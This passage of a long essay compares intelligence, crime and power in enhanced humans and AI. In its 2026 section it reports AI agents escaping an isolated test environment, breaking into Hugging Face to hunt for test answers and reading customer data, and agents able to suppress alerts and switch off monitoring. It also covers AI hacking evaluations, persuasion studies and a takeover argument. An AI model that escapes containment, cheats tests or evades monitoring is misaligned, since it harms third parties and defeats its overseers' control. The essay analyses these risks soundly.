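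These cases say little about how often brilliant offenders fail, because the ones who were never caught don't appear in such stories.

### Beyond the human range

Someone with an IQ of 205, Benson-Tilsen's target for strong amplification, would be nearly four standard deviations above Oleson's high-IQ group. No study of arrests includes anyone that intelligent. The studies also measure how clever offenders fare against police forces made up of ordinary people using methods designed for ordinary criminals. Both the makeup of police forces and their methods could change.

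In Live Science's *What If Humans Were Twice as Intelligent?*, the psychologist Earl Hunt considers a world where everyone has an IQ of about 200. He expects less petty crime but thinks white-collar crime might become more common and more sophisticated. The officials who enforce the rules would be smarter too, and Hunt doesn't know which side would win. He also asks what would happen if only 10 percent of people became hugely intelligent, in which case much would depend on whether any of them joined the police.

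If none did, the outcome would depend on how much of the chance of conviction an offender could control. Suppose an ordinary thief has a 50 percent chance of conviction and each additional standard deviation of intelligence removes a fifth of the part that depends on the thief's own skill. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the answer can vary:

| Standard deviations above average | Chance of conviction if skill affects all of it | Chance of conviction if skill affects half of it |
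|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 3 | 26% | 38% |
| 5 | 16% | 33% |
| 7 | 10% | 30% |

At one standard deviation above average, the two columns differ by only 5 percentage points, which a survey of ordinary offenders could easily miss. At seven, the difference determines whether the finance director steals. Life imprisonment deters her only while her chance of conviction is above 22 percent. In the middle column, her chance falls below that before she is four standard deviations above average, but in the last column it never falls below 25 percent, because she can't control informers, accidents and some of the traces she leaves.

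## What happened to institutions when AI problem-solving improved sharply in 2026?

No police force has ever faced an offender seven standard deviations above average in intelligence. But in 2026, several institutions faced AI systems that had quickly become very good at solving problems they relied on being hard. Companies rely on well-defended networks being hard to enter, banks on certain mathematical problems being almost impossible to solve, and universities on important theorems being hard to prove. According to the argument about enhanced minds, order should weaken in such a situation before it can adapt.

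### Breaking into a hardened network

In April, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. No model had done this before. AISI then tested newer models on a much harder network called Zero Energy and published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

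Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it took five months to design, build and secure. A security firm helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberate weak point for the models to find.

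Each model started with a computer connected to the network but no account on the company's systems. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research computers. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports the median times and costs:

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
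| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

$168 would buy less than two hours of work from a human specialist charging $100 an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may not always succeed, since a model with a 78 percent success rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of twelve straight successes. Still, the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold out for much longer. Its staff had also never before seen models in these tests form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools.

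Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. One of Windows's protections was also off, because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. A misconfigured router made internal services easier for the models to reach than they should have been. But the network had no careless employees or forgotten old systems to exploit, and human guidance might have improved the models' results.

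Most importantly, the test left out human defenders. Automatic software protected the computers, but nobody was watching for an intruder or trying to remove one. A burglar who has fifteen hours alone in a building can open doors that he would never reach if guards responded. In terms of the coalition model, the test showed that the attacker was strong but did not set a group of defenders against it.

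### Attacks on real organisations

AI was already affecting real networks before these results came out. In September, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but experts had not seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November, the NCSC had noticed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining hacking software with cheap AI models, and one such tool was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission.

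The attacks exploited old weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all of them. AI mainly made it cheaper to look for weaknesses. Suppose a break-in attempt has a 1 percent chance of earning a criminal $10,000, so it is worth $100 on average. If each attempt takes two days of skilled work, the criminal will look for better targets. If software can make the attempt for $20, the criminal can profitably attack thousands of organisations, including many that always had poor security but were never worth the effort before.

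Defenders can use the same tools. Linux kernel maintainers fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The British government tested frontier models on its own networks and found hundreds of potential problems, some critical. It has also set aside £70 million for a centre that will look for vulnerabilities across the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents.

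The NCSC believes that defenders will keep a "structural advantage" because they own the systems, can change them and can decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Both could be right. A security fix protects only the organisations that install it, and even government-linked hackers often get in through flaws for which a fix already exists. Better AI can find the flaw and write the fix, but somebody at each company still has to approve the update and perhaps shut down a factory for an hour to install it.

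NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) responds to the Zero Energy results. It is addressed to all organisations, including the many that have not yet done the basics.

### Suing the maker

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They also accessed five customer datasets.

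This was a brief case of regulatory escape, although the agents escaped a company's supervision rather than a government's. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that agents were getting out. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that in October, OpenAI reported finding agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

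California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state didn't have to find or outwit 700 AI agents, because it could sue the company that had been running them. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

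The penalties alone might not deter such a company. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If a court found that each of the two defendants committed one violation per incident, the penalties for 80 incidents would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

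The law was also much slower than the agents. The attack was over in less than three days, and California sued 118 days after OpenAI announced the attack. A lawsuit can give companies a reason to be more careful, but it cannot stop an attack in progress. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments, but in July Hugging Face had only itself to rely on.

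### Cryptography

Encryption keeps messages and payments secret by using mathematical problems that are easy for someone with the right key and too hard for anyone else. A large quantum computer could solve some of these widely used problems. Nobody has built one, but governments want everyone to move to "post-quantum" methods before somebody does. Two of the new American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, hide secrets in lattices, which are regular grids of points in very many dimensions.

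On November 30, Anthropic published mathematical results that its unreleased models had found. The most prominent was a new way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of lattice behind both standards. The attack's cost grows much more slowly than that of earlier attacks as the problem gets bigger, but it starts from an enormous level. Invented numbers show how both can be true. Suppose that an old attack on a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, and that the new one takes 2 to the power of 16 × (log₂ *n*)²:

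| Size of problem (*n*) | Steps for the old attack | Steps for the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |

The new attack is far worse for small problems and far better for large ones. The standards keep *n* at 256 and add security by combining more lattice components, which means the new attack needs even more computation. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest versions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

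The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a new panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Anthropic gave several of them the results two weeks before publication so they could publish their assessment on the same day. They used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate its cost. Ordinary experts may therefore be able to check discoveries they couldn't have made, partly with help from the same kind of intelligence. On December 3, the American standards agency NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

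The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon, and Anthropic has less long-term confidence in this kind of lattice than before. The panel still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far less effort. It also wants engineers to design systems that let them quickly replace a broken method, and standards bodies to approve alternatives that use different mathematics. These precautions are sensible because nobody can predict what an attacker will discover next.

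A separate discovery could be more serious. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies told the US government but have not publicly identified the affected methods. They say the public faces no immediate threat, but they now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now.

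Keeping the details secret gives other organisations time to switch, but leaves them unable to judge how urgent the problem is. Rumours spread online that important parts of the banking system would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Switching cannot protect encrypted messages that spies have already copied, because they can store them until they learn how to read them.

In both cases, the discoverers wanted to warn people. The finance director would have told nobody about such a weakness, so she could have used it for years, and the experts would have had no reason to form a panel.

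### Scholarship

Theoretical computer scientists had to deal with too many good papers. The public list of submissions for the 2027 edition of STOC, one of their leading conferences, showed 1,665 papers, up from about 800 for each of the previous two editions. With the same number of reviewers, each would have about twice as many papers to judge.

*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) defends experimental rules that the conference's organisers introduced. They say AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the rules, each author can submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and one author has to explain the work in a video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

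Institutions used to treat a difficult proof as evidence that its author was a good researcher. Once an AI model can find the proof, a correct paper is much weaker evidence of the submitter's ability. Proof-checking software can confirm that every step is valid, but not that the author understands the steps or that the theorem was worth proving.

Universities have the same problem when they hire. Lance Fortnow's blog post *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal from some theory faculty, who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, in addition to any earlier ones. Committees would also test how well candidates understood the works. Under this proposal, a long list of recent papers would be weak evidence of ability, although it would have been impressive a few years ago.

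The response was quick because a conference can change its rules from one year to the next without legislation. The response also depends on authors getting their results from AI rather than from their own minds. An enhanced mathematician who had proved five remarkable theorems herself could explain them all on video. The cap on submissions would still limit her, but the test of understanding would make her look even better compared with her rivals.

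### Who could respond quickly?

Experts were fastest when they only had to assess a discovery. Changing what thousands of organisations do took much longer, and much of that work had barely begun by early December:

| What happened | First response | Slower response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic shared its lattice results on November 16 | Panel's assessment after 14 days, NIST's three days later | Approval of alternatives to lattices |
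| OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Private reports to the government | Replacement of both companies' own systems by mid-2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in tests on November 10–13 | Public warning on December 1 | Better security at individual organisations |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July | OpenAI's announcement on July 21 | Subpoena on September 30, lawsuit on November 16 |
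| AI made strong papers easier to write | New rules for STOC 2027 | Changes to academic hiring |

None of these institutions collapsed. But most of the discoveries came from companies that reported them, and the attack on Hugging Face came from agents trying to cheat on a test. Institutions would have less time to respond if determined criminals were the first to use a new ability.

### How long an advantage stays exclusive

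Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April because of its hacking ability. Its lead over its closest rival lasted about a month. By early May, the AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of the institute's hardest individual tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

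Criminals may prefer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In early December, the best of them was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The gap may be wider in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

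GPT-6 Astra's first benchmark results appeared in September 2026. If Epoch AI's estimate holds, a downloadable model could match its hacking ability in March or April 2027. Users could remove that model's safeguards, and nobody could withdraw it once it was released. OpenAI and Anthropic might still be replacing their own cryptography then, and most organisations have fewer engineers than either company.

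Once a model is widely available, the police can buy the same help that its developer has, but so can thousands of criminals. Organisations that used the months before then to fix their systems will be much safer than those that waited.

### A theft that needed little AI

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's investigation, the hackers prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

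In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element in the hack and that the other steps needed no AI. Patient attackers had found employees they could deceive, as fraudsters did long before computers.

A spectacular crime like this theft isn't necessarily evidence of superior intelligence. A government can give hackers salaries, time and a safe place to live, none of which the finance director would gain from another 50 IQ points. The case also suggests that a company can become more vulnerable by giving its staff powerful AI, since an intruder who takes control of the tool gains its abilities and access.

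### How enhanced people would differ

A company can run 700 copies of a new model on the day it finishes training, so society doesn't get the long warning it would have while enhanced children grew up. But defenders can copy a model too, whereas a police force that wanted an enhanced detective would have to recruit one. If there were only twelve in the country, banks would probably outbid it.

Selling also spreads the advantages of AI much faster than those of human enhancement. An enhanced person could sell her advice but not the ability to produce it, so her lead over ordinary humans could last for the rest of her life, while an AI company's lead over its rivals lasts months.

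Enhanced people would also be harder to test than AI models. The AI Security Institute could start GPT-6.2 Astra twelve times from the same position, with its safeguards off, and see what it did. An enhanced person would remember the first attempt, might not want to reveal how good she was, and could refuse to take part. If a model proves too dangerous, its owner can withdraw it from sale or a government can restrict access to it, provided nobody has released the weights, but a court can imprison an enhanced person only after convicting her of a crime.

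The threat of prison at least gives an enhanced adult a reason to obey the law, which it could not have given the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But those agents had an owner that California could sue. If an enhanced adult robbed a pension fund, neither her parents nor the clinic that treated her would normally be responsible, so detectives would have to catch her.

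## Does higher intelligence turn into power over other people?

Power over other people is the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't, and it usually comes from money, an official position or a large number of supporters. If a finance director steals $40 million and is never caught, only the people she pays have to obey her. If intelligence reliably led to money, position or supporters, the people at the top of companies and governments should be far more intelligent than everyone else.

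### Income

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared Swedish men's scores on the military intelligence tests from the study of violent crime with what the men later earned. The tests came first, so high pay can't have caused the high scores. The sample was 59,000 men, according to the abstract quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2023). More intelligent men generally earned more, but above €60,000 a year, average intelligence stopped rising with pay. It levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of 115, and the best-paid 1 percent scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

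Prestige showed a similar pattern. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige among doctors, judges, professors and members of parliament are unrelated to intelligence. The researchers suspect that luck and family background matter more near the top. The University of Amsterdam (2023) points out that the study covered only men in one country and considered only their cognitive skills.

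In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, a preliminary analysis of very similar Finnish records, Terviö (2023) found no plateau. Average intelligence rose even faster among the highest earners. Men in the top 1 percent of earners were on average at the 80th percentile for intelligence, compared with the 68th for men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Terviö could not explain why the two countries differed.

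In both countries, though, most of the best-paid men are not extraordinarily intelligent. If pay depended on intelligence alone, everyone in the top 1 percent of earners would have an IQ above about 135.

Extra intelligence can still benefit the person who has it. When Terviö grouped the Finnish men by intelligence instead of by pay, average earnings rose all the way up the scale. But there are too few very intelligent men to fill the highest-paid jobs, and many of them do other work. For example, about 7 percent of the men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors with patents, compared with less than 1 percent of those below the median.

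### Chief executives and politicians

The Swedish army's records also cover the heads of companies. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, studied 1.3 million men, of whom about 26,000 became chief executives. Besides intelligence and height, the army recorded "noncognitive ability", which psychologists judged in an interview from signs such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. The table compares the median head of a large company, meaning one with more than $1.3 billion in assets, with the rest of the population:

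| Measure | Share of the population below the median large-company CEO |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | 83% |
| Noncognitive ability | 92% |
| Height | 74% |
| All three combined | 95% |
| Income | 99.9% |

Scoring higher than 83 percent of people corresponds to an IQ of about 114. Doctors, lawyers and engineers scored slightly higher than these CEOs on intelligence but lower on noncognitive ability. In predicting who became a CEO, noncognitive ability counted for nearly twice as much as intelligence, and an extra centimetre of height counted for as much as about 0.9 IQ points.

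About 17 percent of large-company CEOs came from the most intelligent 4 percent of the population, so a man in that group was about four times as likely as average to run a large company. But the figures imply that there were only about 150 large-company CEOs, so his chance was only about one in 2,000. More than 100 times as many men in other management jobs had a better combination of traits than the median large-company CEO but did not become one during the study's seven years.

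Family connections could make up for lower scores. Founders and heirs who ran family companies scored about half a standard deviation (7 or 8 IQ points) lower on intelligence than the CEOs of other companies. An heir whose family owns the shares can get the job even if other candidates are smarter.

Swedish politicians are also more able than average. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) measured ability partly with the army's tests of intelligence and leadership. Ability rose at each step from unsuccessful council candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. The mayors and members of parliament were about as able as people in elite occupations. Politicians were also more able than their own siblings, so a privileged upbringing can't fully explain their advantage.

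Swedish political parties seem to promote able people regardless of social class. A dictator may care more about loyalty than ability when choosing ministers, and might see an exceptionally intelligent minister as a threat.

### Can a leader be too intelligent?

In 1985, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that a leader can be too intelligent for the people they lead. In one version of his model, leaders influence people who are less intelligent than they are but close enough to understand them, which he took to mean within one standard deviation. More intelligent people reduce a leader's influence, because they can criticise the leader's ideas and offer better ones. This gives:

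**influence = share of the group up to one standard deviation below the leader − share of the group above the leader**

For a group with an average IQ of 100, the formula gives these results:

| Leader's IQ | Can follow the leader | Can outshine the leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 115 | 34% | 16% | 18 |
| 118 | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 130 | 14% | 2% | 11 |
| 145 | 2% | 0.1% | 2 |

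The best IQ for a leader is about 18 points above the group's average. A group with an average IQ of 100 would do best with a leader at 118, while a group of scientists with an average of 130 would do best with a leader at 148.

*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) examined how intelligence relates to leadership among middle managers, mostly from multinational companies. About eight colleagues anonymously rated each manager on behaviour such as inspiring people and planning strategy. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120, then fell. Their model had predicted a peak at about 124, because the managers' subordinates were probably a little more intelligent than average.

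The evidence for the fall in ratings is thin. Only 171 of the 379 managers had complete data, including an intelligence score, and if their scores followed a bell curve, only about ten were above 128. The ratings also measure colleagues' opinions of a manager, not the manager's results. Antonakis expects very high intelligence to cause fewer problems in strategic jobs that depend on meeting targets, according to the University of Lausanne. Similarly, more brilliant American presidents have tended to perform better in office, but the most brilliant won their elections by the narrowest margins.

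The model predicts almost no influence for someone with an IQ of 205, but this also depends on the assumption that leaders don't simplify what they say. An enhanced person might be excellent at explaining things, or could leave the speeches to a likeable ally.

### Persuasion beyond the human range

AI lets researchers study persuasion beyond the human range. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, the models moved opinions an average of 9.4 points towards the position they argued for. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions 15.9 points on average,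 and 26.5 points among people who had started out opposed.

They also measured what made the models more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| Adapting the argument to the individual | 0.4 points |
| Training with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Choosing each reply with software trained to predict persuasion (freely available models) | 2.3 points |
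| Using a newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 points |

Computing power, the closest thing in the table to general ability, affected persuasiveness less than how developers trained a model after building it. Some techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The best strategy was to fill the conversation with claims that someone could check, but when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

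The experiment didn't include human persuaders, but a later one did. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a tournament to find persuasive members of the public, and also recruited professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Most of them competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants chatted by text without knowing whether their partner was human. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics:

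| Persuader | Change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI at human speed and message length | about 9.7 points |
| AI without these limits | about 13.9 points |

None of the 275 people in the public and debating groups did better than the AI average. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but it did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

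The AI lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers slowed it down. Without limits, it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. An enhanced person would also have to type at human speed, so she might be no more persuasive in a text conversation than a very good debater. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the slowed AI still made about twelve per conversation, and the coached debaters did just as well with fewer than five.

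The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. If a campaign held one such conversation with every tenth voter, average opinion would shift by 1.3 points at first, which could matter in a close election, but the shift would shrink to 0.2 points several months later. Few voters may be willing to spend 14 minutes arguing with an AI unless someone pays them, as the researchers paid their participants.

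Power depends more on what people do than on what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get people to sign. AI mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

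A would-be ruler could use both effects, because she needs opponents to change their minds and supporters to act. But signing a petition is free and takes a minute, whereas someone who joins a coup could be killed. In the experiment with expert persuaders, AI also raised more for charity than professional canvassers did, but participants were giving away part of a £1 bonus.

If both sides in an election used the same AI, much of the advantage it gave them would cancel out. The company that built it would still have some power, but that power would come from deciding which positions the AI would argue for rather than from intelligence.

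### Cortés and Pizarro

Writers who think a small, capable group could overpower a large society often cite the Spanish conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the conquerors had better technology than their opponents, though not enormously better, and that experience and cunning also helped them. He concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region without a huge lead, and that an AI system might do the same.

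Historians tend to give more weight to disease and native allies. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) emphasises both, along with steel weapons. The order of events in Mexico supports this view. In June 1520, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed several hundred of his men. Smallpox then killed many people in the city, including the new emperor. When Cortés returned in 1521, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards but tens of thousands of allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. He also had newly built ships on the lake around the city, so disease and allies weren't the only changes since his defeat.

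Pizarro's ambush fits Kokotajlo's account better. His men captured Atahualpa with hardly any native help, and Inca officials kept obeying the captive emperor, even when he told them to collect gold and silver for his ransom. This gave Pizarro control of a chain of command that the Incas had built. But a civil war had just divided the empire, following an epidemic that probably killed the previous emperor, and Pizarro later relied on thousands of allies from peoples the Incas had conquered.

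After readers objected that he had underrated disease, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption. The objection does not apply to his third example, Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured several major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the early 1500s without a comparable advantage from disease. However, Albuquerque took ports that his ships could help defend and did not conquer the empires behind them.

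The famous conquests are also a biased sample, since few people remember the expeditions that failed. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and the same kinds of weapons as Cortés, but only four of the men reached Mexico.

There is no reason to think that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas. Pizarro couldn't read, and Cortés learned much of what he knew about Aztec politics through Malintzin, an enslaved woman who translated for him. The conquests suggest that a small group with the right advantages can win during a crisis. In the coalition model, Cortés won by joining one large group, the Tlaxcalans, against another, the Aztecs. An enhanced person who wanted to copy him would first have to find a large group willing to fight on her side.

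### Humans and other apes

Chimpanzees are stronger than people for their size, but their survival depends on what people decide. If Bostrom is right that humans owe this dominance to their brains, enhanced minds might gain similar power over ordinary humans.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their dominance mainly to accumulated culture. People inherit tools, recipes and rules that developed over many generations, and nobody could work them all out alone. For example, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate a fern called nardoo, which is poisonous unless prepared properly. The explorers ate it but skipped some of the necessary steps, grew weaker and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

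Henrich also discusses a 2007 experiment in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning from others. Adults would beat chimpanzees at nearly all of these tasks, but they have had decades to learn from other people.

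Henrich illustrates the value of learning from others with two imaginary populations. Each "Genius" has a 10 percent chance of making a certain invention during their lifetime but only one friend to learn from. Each "Butterfly" has a 0.1 percent chance but ten friends. Someone whose friend has the invention learns it from that friend half the time. If *p* is the chance of making the invention alone and *n* is the number of friends, the share of people who end up with it is:

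**share = *p* + (1 − *p*) × [1 − (1 − share ÷ 2)ⁿ]**

The first *p* covers the people who make the invention themselves, and the rest covers those who learn it from at least one friend. The share settles at 18 percent for the Geniuses and 99.9 percent for the Butterflies, although each Butterfly is 100 times worse at inventing.

An enhanced person living among ordinary humans would be highly inventive and would also have many people to learn from. She would almost certainly have every useful invention in circulation, but so would her neighbours. Her advantage would be in making new inventions, which her neighbours could then learn from her unless she kept them secret.

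Culture alone can't explain human dominance, because chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to read or build engines. Humans also needed a brain capable of learning these things, which ordinary people already have. Ordinary people would be in the chimpanzees' position only if they couldn't learn enhanced people's ideas, like the languages in Hibbard's scenario.

### Can intelligence acquire money, position and supporters?

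In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people can now alter the planet's climate because their knowledge and tools have improved, not because their brains have. The general objection to equating intelligence with power is that power comes from resources, position and numbers, so a brilliant person with none of these can do little compared with a mediocre president, who can start a war.

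An intelligent person can get all three by earning money, winning promotion and recruiting supporters, but this takes time. Suppose an enhanced investor starts with $100,000 and earns 20 percent a year, while someone with $1 billion earns 5 percent. She will catch up after 69 years. If she earns 50 percent a year, it will take 26 years. If she earns 20 percent but starts with $40 million, it will take 24 years, so a large starting fortune helps her slightly more than an enormous improvement in skill. A sudden jump in intelligence would not necessarily bring a sudden jump in power, and other people would have years to notice what she was doing.

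The conquests and the rise of humans can't settle this disagreement, because too many advantages came together. Comparisons that hold some of those advantages constant are more informative. Swedish politicians were more able than their siblings, who grew up in the same families, so their success suggests that ability does help people win office. The heirs who run family companies show that position can make up for a lack of ability. In the persuasion experiments, the AI lost its advantage when it was slowed and could no longer produce so many words, even though its model and knowledge stayed the same. This evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Within the human range, intelligence helps people compete for power, but it rarely outweighs everything else.

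The persuasion results count against their prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, though. AI has since beaten trained people at changing opinions and at persuading others to give money away. These results don't show whether it could persuade a prison guard to open a cell.

Intelligence may also be less useful for strategy than for solving set problems. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* observes that millions of people probably have IQs above 145, but almost none of them are trying to reduce the dangers of AI. The commenter takes this as a sign that higher intelligence does little for strategic judgement. This inference assumes that these people would agree about which problem is most urgent, and many may have different priorities.

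A group of enhanced people could gain power more easily than one enhanced person. Benson-Tilsen worries that the first large group might form a close community, become overconfident and persuade society to let it pursue dangerous research. Its members would already support one another, and ordinary humans might trust them too much because of their intelligence. But people with similar abilities often compete for the same jobs, and a group of very ambitious people might not stay united for long.

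Computer networks provide the best evidence that intelligence can lead directly to power. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network without money, a senior position or anyone's support inside the company, because a computer carries out commands from anyone with the right password. Soldiers and officials, however, can ask who is giving the orders and refuse to carry them out. An enhanced person could therefore take control of an automated pension fund much more easily than of an army.

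## Would a sudden gap bring conflict between the enhanced and everyone else?

People sometimes attack a group that has done them no harm because they fear what it will do later. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, the health-law scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) expect this fear to turn ordinary humans against genetically altered ones. They argue that human cloning would lead people to alter embryos in the hope of "better" children, which, if it worked, would create a new species or subspecies. Its members would probably see ordinary humans as savages, "fit for slavery or slaughter", and ordinary humans might kill them first. Annas and colleagues consider this danger predictable enough to call such genetic experiments potential weapons of mass destruction, and they want a treaty against them.

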